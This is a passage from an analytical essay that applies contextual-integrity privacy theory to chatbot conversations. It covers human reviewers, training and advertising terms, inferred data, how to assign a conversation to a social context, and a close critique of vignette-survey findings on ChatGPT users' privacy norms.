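The evidence that users were surprised is limited. Cox offers his own guess and quotes one person who works with the prompts, who said of users, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" was analysing their chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that people routinely ask the chatbot to keep secrets, which may suggest that they don't expect anyone else to read their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users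 that humans may read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the story appeared.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human review. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it does so for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats. Google's one line of text identifies the recipient, which the phrase about improving services does not.

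European law requires something similar. In *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment that Constantin cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies before it transfers their data, and that courts must judge the duty from the company's point of view. OpenAI therefore can't avoid this duty by arguing that a contractor can't work out who wrote a prompt.

### What the terms say about training and advertising

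OpenAI's transmission principle for training is that it may use the woman's conversations unless she opts out, but it promises to exclude only new conversations after she does. If she changes the setting the next morning, that promise doesn't cover what she wrote the night before. Deleting the conversation may not help either. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except for material that it de-identified and separated from her account while she allowed training.

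Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change to an opt-out in September 2025. Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If they allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years.

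Anthropic's opt-out also has two exceptions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic still uses conversations to improve its models if its systems flagged them for safety review or the user reported them. ConductAtlas finds the same exceptions in the policy that took effect in July 2026. A conversation about depression could plausibly be flagged, so the woman's opt-out might not cover the conversation she most wanted to keep private.

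OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* dates the first ad tests to February 2026, in the United States, on the free plan and a paid plan called Go. The company selects ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, the user's past chats and memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad, and not conversations, names or email addresses.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also rules out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a family member or a close friend. That should cover both the woman's depression and her brother's drinking. But the rule depends on how central the subject is, and a passing reference may not count. If she asked for birthday present ideas and mentioned that her brother was trying not to drink, an ad might well appear.

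The rule also concerns only where ads appear. OpenAI lists past chats and memory among the signals for personalised ads, with no exception there for health, so it is unclear whether the conversation about her brother could influence the ads in a later one about holidays. The company does say in its privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people.

An advertiser can learn a little more than the totals. It can give OpenAI hints about the conversations it wants its ad to appear in. When a user clicks the ad and arrives at the advertiser's website, the advertiser can guess what that user was discussing, even though OpenAI has shared none of the conversation.

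### Whether use needs its own column

When OpenAI uses a conversation to choose an ad, the first row of the table can stay the same. Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use, would capture this kind of case.

An assessor who wants to keep to five parameters can write the use into the transmission principle, but this means partly inventing a condition, because nobody stated one about use when the data was shared. The assessor can instead treat the company as more than one recipient. Nissenbaum describes recipients by the capacity in which they act, so a company can be both an adviser and a seller of advertising, just as one person can be somebody's doctor and also her neighbour. This works well for ads, which OpenAI runs on separate systems from the chat model, but less well for training, where the same engineers may run the chatbot and build its successor.

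Adding a sixth column may be unwise. Nissenbaum admits that five independent parameters are already demanding to work with, and someone could easily fill a column headed "use" with a vague entry like "improving our services". The column could also make collection look harmless as long as the company promises to use the data well, an issue Nissenbaum took up in her 2017 manuscript "Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?"

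The column is still worth adding for chatbot conversations. People who object to training are very often objecting to a change of use, and an assessor with nowhere to record that may miss it. The entry should be as specific as the others, for example "to train a model that the provider will sell to the public".

### Whether a model is a recipient

The table leaves open who receives the training data. In Nissenbaum's theory, senders and recipients are people or organisations in social roles, which matter because of what comes with them, such as a doctor's training and duties. A language model has no professional duties, and nobody can hold it to a promise of confidentiality. On this view, the recipient is the company, which already had the conversation, so training by itself creates no new flow between parties. The woman could still object that the company had changed how it used the conversation,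 or that the model might later repeat what she wrote.

Unlike a filing cabinet, a model sometimes repeats its training data, which can include text that users typed in, as Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns. A model that can pass on a user's text closely resembles a recipient of it. If the model does count as a recipient, training is itself a flow and can break a norm even if the model never repeats the text.

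It seems better to treat the model as a channel than as a recipient, because norms apply to parties that can follow or break them. If the model were the recipient, a provider could say that no person had received anything. The assessor can enter the provider as the recipient of the training data and then add a row for each group that will use the finished model. These rows matter because a model that only the provider's staff can use has far fewer potential recipients than one that a billion people can use.

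### Data that the user never typed

The assessor can't always fill in the information type cell just by reading the conversation, because the provider may end up with more information than the conversation contains. In what Nissenbaum calls the data food chain, "higher-order" data is inferred from "lower-order" data. Data brokers, for instance, have used the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. The brokers inferred this label from other records, without anyone disclosing it.

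Chatbot providers make inferences of this kind too. To keep ads away from children, OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals including when they usually use the service and the general topics they discuss. The memory summary that reviewers saw is also higher up the chain than any single conversation. In the example, a provider that noticed the woman writing at four in the morning for several weeks could guess that she wasn't sleeping, even if she hadn't said so.

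Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that legitimately holding lower-order data entitles them to whatever they can infer from it. Her example is a medical insurer that acquires the records of a fitness-tracking company. People may have been content for the fitness company to know their weight and step count, but that doesn't entitle the insurer to a prediction about their hearts. Sometimes people come to restrict the raw data because of what it reveals, as Americans did with Social security numbers once it was clear how useful they were to fraudsters, but she doesn't claim that the stricter norm always wins. In her view each inferred flow needs its own evaluation, so it needs its own row in the table. Some of these flows will turn out to be acceptable, such as the age estimate, which many parents would welcome.

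Contextual integrity is harder to apply at the bottom of the chain. Nissenbaum calls the data there "data primitives", such as the electrical pulse behind a mouse click, GPS coordinates, and the readings from a phone's motion sensors. She compares them to a mark in wet sand, which is only a shape until somebody recognises it as a footprint, perhaps an escaped prisoner's. Norms govern information that means something to people. There is no norm about motion-sensor readings, so an assessor can't use contextual integrity to judge whether a flow of them is appropriate, even though researchers have used such readings to predict whether a phone's owner is impulsive.

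Nissenbaum replies that rival theories do no better, since consent to the collection of sensor readings means little if people don't know what the readings reveal. But the assessor still has an empty cell. In 2019 she had no full solution, but she and several colleagues were working on a supplement based on the origin of data, for cases where the information type no longer gives enough protection. She also wanted companies to have to show that their inferences do no harm. Some of these companies make inferences as their business, so they know very well what they can infer.

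An assessor can ask the provider what it derives from conversations, times and clicks, and what it plans to derive. If the provider doesn't know, the assessor should write "unknown" in the cell, because leaving it blank makes the flow look safer than it is.

### The omissions that do most damage

The most damaging shortcut is probably to list only "the provider" as the recipient, which can leave a few hundred contractors out of the description. Leaving out a data subject is almost as bad. Nissenbaum allows an assessor to skip a parameter when the setting makes its value obvious, as it usually does in health care, where the data subject is the patient. With a chatbot, skipping the data subject would leave out the brother, who never dealt with the provider.

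Assessors can also miss flows that happen only in certain circumstances. OpenAI's US privacy policy allows it to pass personal data to a buyer if the company is sold, and to government authorities for several legal reasons. Users start some of these flows themselves. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes chats, some of them intimate, that people had set to share publicly and that Google then indexed. If the woman shared a link so that her sister could read the advice, other people might be able to read it too.

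Providers also receive data about users from other companies. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stated in April 2026 that it receives purchase data from advertisers. An assessor who traces only where conversation data goes will miss these purchase records, which can add a good deal to what a provider knows about someone.

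The table also needs a date, because a careful description from 2024 would not have included an advertiser. When Privacy International published *From chatbots to adbots* in November 2024, OpenAI had said that it wasn't interested in putting ads into ChatGPT's conversations. Privacy International advised readers to be skeptical of that, and OpenAI began testing them less than fifteen months later.

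Even a complete and current table can fail if its labels are too vague. "The provider" identifies a business but not the capacity in which it received the woman's words, which the theory requires. That capacity depends on the conversation's social context, since she might have written to the business as she would to a counsellor, a friend or a search engine.

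## Deciding which social context a chatbot conversation belongs to

Suppose that earlier that afternoon, before bringing up her brother, the woman had asked the chatbot to check her daughter's algebra homework, tell her whether her landlord could keep her deposit, and help her write a letter to a friend whose father had died.

Offline, she might have taken these matters to a teacher, a lawyer and a friend, who follow different norms. A teacher can tell a parent how a child is getting on, but a lawyer who repeated a client's story to outsiders could be in serious trouble. The chatbot looks the same in all four conversations, and one company receives them under one set of terms. An assessor therefore has to identify the context to know which norms the training plan must meet. The choice of context can also decide the outcome, since someone who thinks of the last conversation as counselling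 will object to training on it much more readily than someone who thinks of it as a web search.

### Search engines and libraries

In 2011 Nissenbaum addressed an earlier version of this problem, when American regulators were treating online privacy as a single subject, mostly a matter of consumer protection. She argued that the internet is not itself a context. People bank, shop and worship online, and the norms of those activities still apply there. A bank's customer can reasonably expect the same rules on the website as in the branch. Amazon began without physical shops, but Nissenbaum thought it recognisably similar to the Moravian Book Shop in Pennsylvania, founded in 1745.

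Search engines are hard to assign to a social context because nothing offline works like one. Helen Nissenbaum advised looking for an activity with a similar function or purpose, even if people go about it quite differently. People use search engines to do research and follow their curiosity, which is also why they go to libraries. Many public libraries promptly delete their records of what people consult, so that nobody can leak them, demand them or be tempted to sell them. Nissenbaum concluded that search companies should keep search histories strictly confidential, and perhaps delete them promptly too.

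Nissenbaum argued, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that a service people pay for need not be governed only by market norms. Patients pay private doctors, for example, and still expect more from them than the pursuit of profit. Her argument answers the possible objection that Google, unlike a public library, is a business.

Much of this applies to chatbots. The woman's question about the deposit is the same whether she types it into a search engine or a chatbot. The case for confidentiality is in one respect even stronger with a chatbot, because she had to describe her brother to get advice that fitted him, whereas a library user can borrow a book about alcoholism without telling the librarian whose drinking worries her.

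The library analogy works less well for deletion. A library can delete its record of what someone read without serving them worse, but a tutor who forgot every lesson would be a poor tutor. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans about the AI assistants they used. Seven welcomed the assistant's memory because it saved them from explaining their disability again. A librarian also leaves the reader to judge the book, whereas a chatbot gives advice, and people who advise others usually owe them more than confidentiality. The library is therefore a good model for looking things up, but it doesn't cover everything people expect from an adviser.

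### Going by the purpose of each conversation

The method closest to Nissenbaum's advice is to ask what the user is trying to do in each conversation. A request for help with algebra then belongs to education, and a question about a deposit belongs to legal advice. This works even if the provider never advertised the chatbot for either purpose, and it connects each conversation to norms that developed to support that activity.

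The typical error in deciding which social context a conversation belongs to is mistaking its topic for its purpose. A psychology student might ask about depression for an essay. The sentence "my brother has started drinking again" could come from a worried sister, a novelist writing dialogue, or someone preparing for a custody hearing.

A conversation can also belong to more than one context. *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, observes that several social contexts can matter at once, or one after another, and still remain separate. They are much harder to keep separate once a system stores them together as data. One participant recalled a chatbot bringing up an old advertisement from his social media feed as if it were relevant to an unrelated conversation.

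The woman's last conversation falls into at least two contexts, because she mentions her depression and wants advice about her family. An assessor could compare it to seeing a counsellor or to confiding in a friend. These relationships have different norms. A counsellor keeps notes and may have to break a confidence if someone is in danger, while a friend keeps no file but might speak privately to the brother. Yet either would betray her by giving her words to a company to improve its product. The assessor therefore doesn't have to choose between them to judge the training plan, though the choice would matter for other questions, such as whether the provider should alert anybody if she seemed suicidal.

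### Sorting conversations means reading them

A provider has to read conversations to sort them by purpose. Using human reviewers creates the same flow of information that surprised ChatGPT's users. Using software seems less intrusive because software already processes every message to reply. But a label such as "family, alcohol" is new information about the woman, and it is easier to search and pass on than the conversation itself.

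Most chatbots already do something similar to classifying a conversation's context when they give it a title. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how an outside company's tracking script on a chatbot site can send that company the title and, on some platforms, the user's own words. If the tracker also has the user's email address, it can link the subject of the conversation to a person.

Software can't tell which social context a conversation belongs to until the user has typed some of it. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026), OpenAI announced a separate health section of ChatGPT and planned to suggest that people move there if they began a health conversation elsewhere. By then they might already have described their symptoms in the ordinary chat.

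Users could label their own conversations, but this only helps if the system follows the labels. Taheri and colleagues interviewed someone who kept separate personas for nutrition and mental health in the same assistant. When this person asked it, outside either persona, where to go for dinner with a friend, it objected that the dinner didn't fit their diet. Labelling also takes effort, and four of the eight participants who discussed controls for individual messages didn't want them.

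A provider can limit the harm by using a conversation's context label only to apply a stricter rule, and by deleting the label with the conversation. It will still misclassify some conversations, so it needs a rule for those whose purpose is unknown.

### One default for the whole service

A single default doesn't require reading the conversation, and users can learn it once, but it will suit some conversations badly. Training unless the user opts out may be fine for the algebra, but it exposes what the woman wrote about her brother. A default of no training protects her, but the provider loses a lot of homework questions that few people would have minded sharing.

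People can also treat the service itself as the context. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, under which companies would use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. Google and privacy campaigners both welcomed the proposal. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) warned that they might not really agree, because they could mean different things by "context". She distinguished four meanings, which were a technology platform, an industry sector, a business model, and a social domain such as health care. She argued that only the last would take privacy policy meaningfully beyond existing practice. If the context is the business model, a company whose business model is to improve its chatbot with users' conversations respects the context whenever it trains on them.

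A strict default doesn't have to involve this mistake. It can be a precaution for conversations whose context nobody has established, without implying that they all belong to the same one. The precaution seems justified because wrongly training on a conversation is harder to correct than wrongly leaving it out. A provider can ask the user later for a conversation it left out, but it can't easily remove one from a model it has already trained.

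Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, criticise uniform protection in a related field. They reviewed research on "prompt privacy", which means protecting what people type from the company that runs the model or from anyone who intercepts it. Of 228 papers drawn from four surveys, they kept the 31 that dealt with this problem. More than three quarters of those weren't designed for a particular use, and more than half didn't discuss when the protection would fail. Only six of the listed papers have a specific use, mostly tasks such as summarising text or answering email, and just one, on clinical notes, clearly concerns a social context. The researchers also examined 11 publicly available privacy tools, all of which were for general chatbot use.

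They illustrate the problem with this using three imaginary users. Avery is planning for a marathon and worries about targeted advertising. Sasha summarises confidential documents for an employer. Tao, who isn't a native English speaker, wants quick help with casual emails. A tool that strips out names and other identifiers would probably be enough for Tao, but it could leave Sasha's company exposed. It would also leave the woman's depression and her brother's drinking in the text.

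Ganesh and colleagues doubt that better engineering will produce one tool that works for everybody. A tool that adapts to every context requires its users to know a lot about privacy, while a simple tool can't adapt very far. They argue that imperfect protection isn't necessarily better than none, because it may give people a false sense of security and lead them to share more than they otherwise would. That is plausible, but their review doesn't measure how often it happens.

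Their count of tools also somewhat overstates the problem, because five of the 11 run the model on the user's own computer. If the woman used one of those, no company would receive her words, and nobody would have to decide which context they belonged to.

### The role a product claims

Ganesh and colleagues propose separating uses whose privacy needs differ substantially, wherever this is reasonably possible. They cite ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare as examples, though they don't endorse using language models in health care. With separate products, the context is clear before the user types anything. Tutoring and companion chatbots could also be separate products.

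Nissenbaum had made a similar point about websites. A company that calls its site a university, a bank or a medical centre invites users to understand and judge what happens there by the norms of that kind of institution. She argued that to stay true to that description, the company must keep its data in a separate compartment for each context, even if it owns all the compartments.

However, a company can change the compartments whenever it likes, as OpenAI did between January and November 2026 while the norms of health care stayed the same. In January it promised that it would not train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health, and that health information would never flow back into a user's other chats. When OpenAI began a wider American launch in July, its *Health in ChatGPT* still ruled out training on connected medical records and on conversations that used them. Its *Health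 Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, keeps the ban for the synced records themselves, but OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If memory is on, these conversations can also create memories for future chats.

A product can also attract the trust people place in a role without taking on that role's duties. OpenAI describes its health feature as supporting medical care, not replacing it, and says it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. That is sensible medical advice, but it also distances the company somewhat from the role of a doctor. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) quotes Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointing out that America's health privacy law protects data only when certain parties hold it, such as health care providers and insurers.

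The method doesn't settle the woman's case, because she was using a general-purpose chatbot that claimed no particular role. Her situation is common. When OpenAI announced the separate section, it estimated that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. A claimed role should therefore be able to add to the duties that come from the conversation's purpose, but not remove any. A companion app that describes itself as entertainment would still have to treat a user's account of her depression as confidential.

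### Treating AI as uncharted territory

Companies may also overlook existing norms because they believe AI is too new to have any. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, argues that writers on AI ethics have encouraged this belief by drawing up principles and virtues for "the context of AI", which suggests that AI is a separate moral domain. Mussgnug thinks this harmfully directs effort toward inventing norms instead of studying existing ones, and gives developers an excuse to ignore them. A developer who regards a chatbot as a new part of mental health care already has to answer to the norms of mental health care, but if AI is a separate domain, following those norms looks optional.

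Mussgnug's example is the mental health chatbot. Companies offer these chatbots as comparable to therapy while therapists are expensive and scarce. Users describe their most personal troubles, and some companies have shared the data widely, including for targeted marketing. The Mozilla Foundation called this a "data harvesting bonanza" in 2022. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit, faced criticism the same year for sharing user data with its own for-profit spin-off. Therapists have long had norms about who may learn what their patients say, and those norms are enough to show what is wrong here without a new ethics of chatbots.

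The example shows that companies broke existing norms, but not that writing about AI ethics caused them to, since a company with data to sell already has a motive. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of how companies excuse their conduct, because they can answer critics by saying "there are no rules for this yet."

Mental health apps are also an easy case, since they are designed for a particular context. Foundation models are harder to place because they are general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. Mussgnug replies that people also move between contexts. Someone who works in a hospital, sees friends in the evening and goes to church on Sunday is expected to follow the norms of each place. Likewise, a model that developers deploy in more contexts is subject to more norms. Developers could build models that adapt to the setting, make a separate version for each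 context, or forbid some uses. Mussgnug calls this "a tall order but not unreasonable".

People can identify a social context partly from their surroundings, since a hospital and a church look different and contain different people. A chatbot has to work out the context from the text, perhaps with some stored memories, so the problem of sorting conversations into contexts remains. Mussgnug's reply establishes that the norms still apply, but it doesn't explain how the provider can tell which ones.

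### If chatbots are a new context

Chatbot conversations might still be different enough to count as a context of their own. Interviews by Taheri and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Six of the 12 participants found it freer or easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, largely because it needed the information to help them and wouldn't judge them. Another three thought mainly of the company that stores their words, and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. The two groups applied opposite norms to the same kind of chat. Twelve people can't show how common each view is, but no counsellor or library combines two recipients like the assistant and the company in quite this way.

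For cases without a clear precedent, Nissenbaum advised working out the norms from the activity's ends, purposes and values. Her example was a politician's website where citizens can talk back. No existing norm covered the digital traces that visitors left there. The campaign might have found them useful, but the site was meant for frank political discussion, and people speak less frankly if they expect someone to record their views and trade them for money or favours. A norm against recording and trading those views therefore follows from the site's purpose.

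The same reasoning applies to the woman, who, like someone seeking debt advice, has to be candid to get good advice. This supports confidentiality, as did the comparisons with a counsellor and a friend. Keeping people talking and building better models are the provider's aims, even if the provider describes them as the product's purpose. In the website example, Nissenbaum took the purpose from the discussion, not from the campaign's immediate needs.

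The method takes more work to apply where chatbots do something new. No teacher, lawyer or friend would have heard all four of the woman's conversations that afternoon, but a chatbot with memory can connect them. Users often don't choose what it keeps. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user.

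The same need for candour suggests that what she writes in one conversation should stay out of the others unless it is relevant there. Her depression might be relevant if she later asked about sleeping pills, but it should not come up when she and her daughter return to the algebra. Two of the disabled participants proposed much the same test, and one also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing something up.

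## Finding out what the norms are

Most readers will accept without proof that a counsellor or a friend who gave the woman's story to a company would be betraying her. But a provider that wants to train on the conversation has a reason to dispute this, and a regulator needs stronger evidence than intuition.

Nissenbaum regards norms as facts about a society that sociologists and historians can discover. She says one sign of a norm is how people react when someone breaks it. Norms shape what people expect, so people commonly respond to a breach with surprise, shame or anger, and may punish whoever committed it. If people who know all about a practice don't react this way, there is probably no norm against it.

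### Codes, habits and complaints

Where a profession has a code, it is a good place to start. Doctors have sworn for centuries to keep their patients' conditions secret, so the norm is much older than the debate about chatbots. Old codes also tend to have reasons behind them. Nissenbaum explains that without medical secrecy, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, move from one to another or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. This reason helps an assessor judge whether the norm should also apply to a recipient that has sworn no oath, such as a chatbot provider.

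Codes have limits. A profession writes its own code, which may protect its members as well as their clients, and there is no code for friends.

People's habits are evidence of norms in every context, including friendship, but they are easy to misread. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 47% had discussed health or wellness with it, 35% personal finances and about 27% mental health. These figures show only that people accept the flow from user to provider in return for an answer. A provider would be misreading them if it cited them as proof that users don't much mind what happens to their chats, because they don't measure what people think of reviewers reading the chats or of the chats being used for training.

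The provider's inference is a form of the "privacy paradox", the observation that people claim to value privacy and then give their information away. Skeptics conclude that people care about privacy, but not much. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, reply that people adjust what they do to the details of each situation, while survey questions are general. The answers and the actions concern different things, so they can't contradict each other. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* adds that what people buy may not reveal whether they approve of a firm's ethics. For example, someone who uses a chatbot because it writes the best letters hasn't endorsed its data practices.

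Complaints come closest to Nissenbaum's symptom. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, analysed 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found users worried about the collection and sharing of their data. The worry grew after security incidents, and after OpenAI introduced features with doubtful effects on privacy. Complaints are good evidence that a practice has broken a norm, but people can only complain about what they know, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a practice follows the norms. Users could hardly have objected to the contractors of Project Lily before a journalist wrote about them.

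### Why a statute is not a norm

A lawyer might prefer to start with statutes, which are public, precise and usually debated by an elected legislature. Nissenbaum also uses them as evidence. A close analysis found all five of her parameters in American privacy rules for health and financial information, which suggests that legislators specify all five when they need to be exact.

Still, a rule becomes law when a legislature passes it, whereas it is a norm if the people in a social context hold one another to it. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. They also point out that communities under the same law can have different expectations, and that a law can require an information flow that breaks a norm, much as a new technology can cause such a flow.

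The gaps in a statute are just as misleading. America's health privacy law covers only certain holders of data, so an assessor who treated it as the norm would have to conclude that the woman's depression should be confidential when she mentions it to her doctor but not when she types it into a chatbot. That may be right, but the scope of a 1996 law can't establish it.

Another, more general reason to keep statutes and norms apart is that if statutes were norms, any lawful flow would be appropriate by definition. Nobody could then use contextual integrity to criticise a law, and it would add nothing to a check for a lawful basis.

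An assessor should treat a statute as evidence of the norm, and ask who wanted it and whether people follow it when nobody is checking. This may seem to give too little credit to democracy, since a law that makes doctors report an infectious disease seems a better guide than the patients who resent it. But the law is a better guide in that case because reporting serves the purposes of health care, and a bad law can't be defended that way. Laws can also create norms over time, if people come to expect of one another what the law requires.

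### How a factorial vignette survey works

Codes and statutes cover little of a practice as new as chatbot training, so researchers have to ask people directly. They usually use factorial vignettes, which are short scenarios with several blanks. A computer fills each blank at random from a list. One respondent might read that ChatGPT conversations about her health went to a hospital, which had asked for her consent. Another might read that his conversations about work went to an insurer without his knowledge. Each person rates a few dozen scenarios.

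The survey fills each blank at random, independently of the others, so hospitals appear about as often with consent as without it. Apart from chance variation, any difference between the average ratings of hospital and insurer scenarios must therefore come from the recipient. Respondents don't have to explain which detail swayed them, and they may not know.

A regression then estimates all the differences at once. The researcher picks one option for each blank as the baseline and fits an equation of this kind:

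rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u + e

Here b₀ is the average rating of the baseline scenario. Each x is 1 if the scenario contains a particular alternative, such as an insurer in place of a hospital, and 0 if it doesn't, so each b is the number of points that alternative adds to or subtracts from the rating. The respondent's general tendency to rate high or low is u, and e is whatever remains. As a rule of thumb, the true value of each b lies within two standard errors of its estimate. If that range includes zero, the researcher can't distinguish the effect from chance.

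In this simple form, the equation assumes that the effects add up, so replacing a hospital with an insurer changes the rating by the same amount whether the information is a blood test or a love letter. Under contextual integrity, the effect of the recipient depends on the type of information. It is appropriate for a doctor to hear about a patient's symptoms, but not about how the patient voted. Researchers can add terms for such combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and so does the number of ratings needed to measure them.

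### Martin and Nissenbaum's three studies

Nissenbaum and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin did the most to make this the standard way of testing contextual integrity. In their 2016 study, 569 people rated how well scenarios met their privacy expectations. The scenarios varied in who received a type of information and how the recipient used it. Martin and Nissenbaum knew that a complete test would need all five parameters, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note, but used fewer to keep the scenarios easy to read.

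Martin and Nissenbaum tested two older ways of measuring privacy attitudes. One ranks types of information by how "sensitive" people say they are. They found that people's judgments about the use of sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and why. The other, devised by the privacy scholar Alan Westin, sorts people into "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". These categories had little effect on people's judgments compared with the details of the scenario. Even the unconcerned judged that the scenarios, on average, failed to meet their expectations, and all three groups largely agreed on what counted as a violation.

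That agreement matters for the argument over consent because a regulator could simply require what people want if they mostly want the same thing. The regulator has a good reason to let each person choose if it believes that people want very different amounts of privacy.

The second set of studies, reported in *Privacy of Public Data*, examined public records. Martin and Nissenbaum framed it as a challenge to the division between public and private information. People had finely graded expectations even about facts that anyone could look up. For the third set, reported in *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans how appropriate various kinds of location tracking were. Respondents reacted much more strongly to tracking that revealed a place, such as home or work, than to GPS coordinates, although coordinates can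 reveal the same places. The duration of the tracking no longer mattered once the scenario stated what the tracker had inferred. As in the earlier studies, people objected most to data brokers and other companies that aggregate data.

### What 300 ChatGPT users thought

Tran and colleagues applied the method to chatbots. They recruited American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. The sample had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the country does. Each person read 30 scenarios in which somebody had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied in seven ways: the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, which conversations were shared, whether the user had been asked or told about the sharing, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed identifying details. Respondents rated each scenario from 0 to 100 on whether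 it was an appropriate use of their data and again on whether it would concern them, giving 9,000 ratings of each kind.

In the baseline scenario, a hospital in the United States received all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user had been asked for consent, the conversations were anonymous, and software had removed identifying details. The table shows some of the estimated effects of changing one feature of this scenario.

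| Change from the baseline | Effect on appropriateness, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| User told of the collection, but not asked | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| User neither asked nor told | −4.15 | 0.76 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 | 0.58 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | 0.59 |
| Recipient is a big tech company | +1.28 | 1.07 |
| Recipient is an insurer | +0.32 | 1.12 |
| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.71 | 1.17 |
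| Purpose is training future AI models | −0.38 | 1.16 |
| Only health conversations | −0.44 | 0.86 |

Failing to inform users, failing to anonymise, and keeping identifying details each lowered the ratings. Tran and colleagues found no detectable effect for any of the recipients, purposes or types of conversation tested.

Their paper is inconsistent in places. One passage in the results lists only consent and anonymisation as affecting appropriateness, but the introduction also lists the removal of identifying details, which has a larger estimate than anonymisation. For users who were told but not asked, the paper reports a test statistic of −5.42, which would indicate a very strong effect. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives about −0.5, which fits the published p-value of 0.60. The appropriateness figures for foreign countries seem to repeat those for two of the recipients,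 so they are unusable. The estimates and standard errors in the table are the safest guide.

On those estimates, the baseline scenario scores 41.38. Without notice or either safeguard, it scores 41.38 − 4.15 − 1.36 − 2.03 = 33.84. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details together add about 7.5 points, which leaves the score 8.6 points below the neutral midpoint of 50. Choosing the best-rated recipient, purpose and type of conversation as well would raise it to about 44.5, though chance could explain the differences between those options.

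This is a problem for people who rely on consent. Respondents preferred sharing with consent to secret sharing, but on average they still didn't consider it appropriate. Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance and having personal details removed mattered most, but their estimates support only part of that. Respondents rated scenarios in which the user had only been told almost exactly as high as those in which the user had been asked. The four-point difference is between scenarios in which the user knew about the sharing and those in which the user didn't, which supports Susser's case for keeping notice even where consent fails.

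### Whether recipients really don't matter

These users also rated an insurer about the same as a hospital, which fits poorly with Nissenbaum's theory, in which recipients matter a great deal. The standard errors are small enough to rule out an average difference of more than three or four points between any recipient and the hospital.

These averages can hide differences between combinations. The computer filled each blank independently, so some scenarios had hospitals receiving conversations in order to fight terrorism or personalise advertising. Contextual integrity predicts that people will more readily accept a hospital receiving health conversations to assess someone's mental health than to personalise ads. An additive regression averages these cases together. The options allow 10,080 possible scenarios, more than the number of ratings, so the survey could not measure particular combinations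 well. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives. Because the blanks were independent, about a quarter of the scenarios also described conversations as anonymous while leaving the identifying details in, which must have confused some readers.

A second explanation is that the respondents applied a simple norm that nobody outside the chatbot should get the conversations. In every scenario, someone had already shared them. If respondents objected to the sharing itself, who received the conversations would matter little to them, just as a patient whose doctor had spoken to a newspaper might not care which one. The survey can't confirm this because it had no scenario in which the conversations stayed with the provider. For the same reason, it doesn't quite cover the woman's case, in which the provider wants to train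 its own model.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that people did distinguish between flows. Asked whether they would let a chatbot use their data in return for more personalised replies, they averaged 62.9 out of 100 for their chat history, 34.9 for their search history and 16.6 for their email. They were nearly neutral about using chat history to improve search results, at 47.7, but against using it to make their social media posts more popular, at 26.6. Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering the study plan, so the answers call for some caution, but the gaps are large.

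Averaging can't be the full explanation, because it affects other vignette surveys too, and they did find effects. Tran and colleagues modelled their survey on one of Facebook users by Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton. That study, *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data*, found that comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose, and whether people knew about the collection. Perhaps people think of chats differently from posts, or perhaps 30 scenarios with seven blanks each are too much to read carefully. The median respondent finished the survey in 17 and a half minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds to read each scenario and rate it twice.

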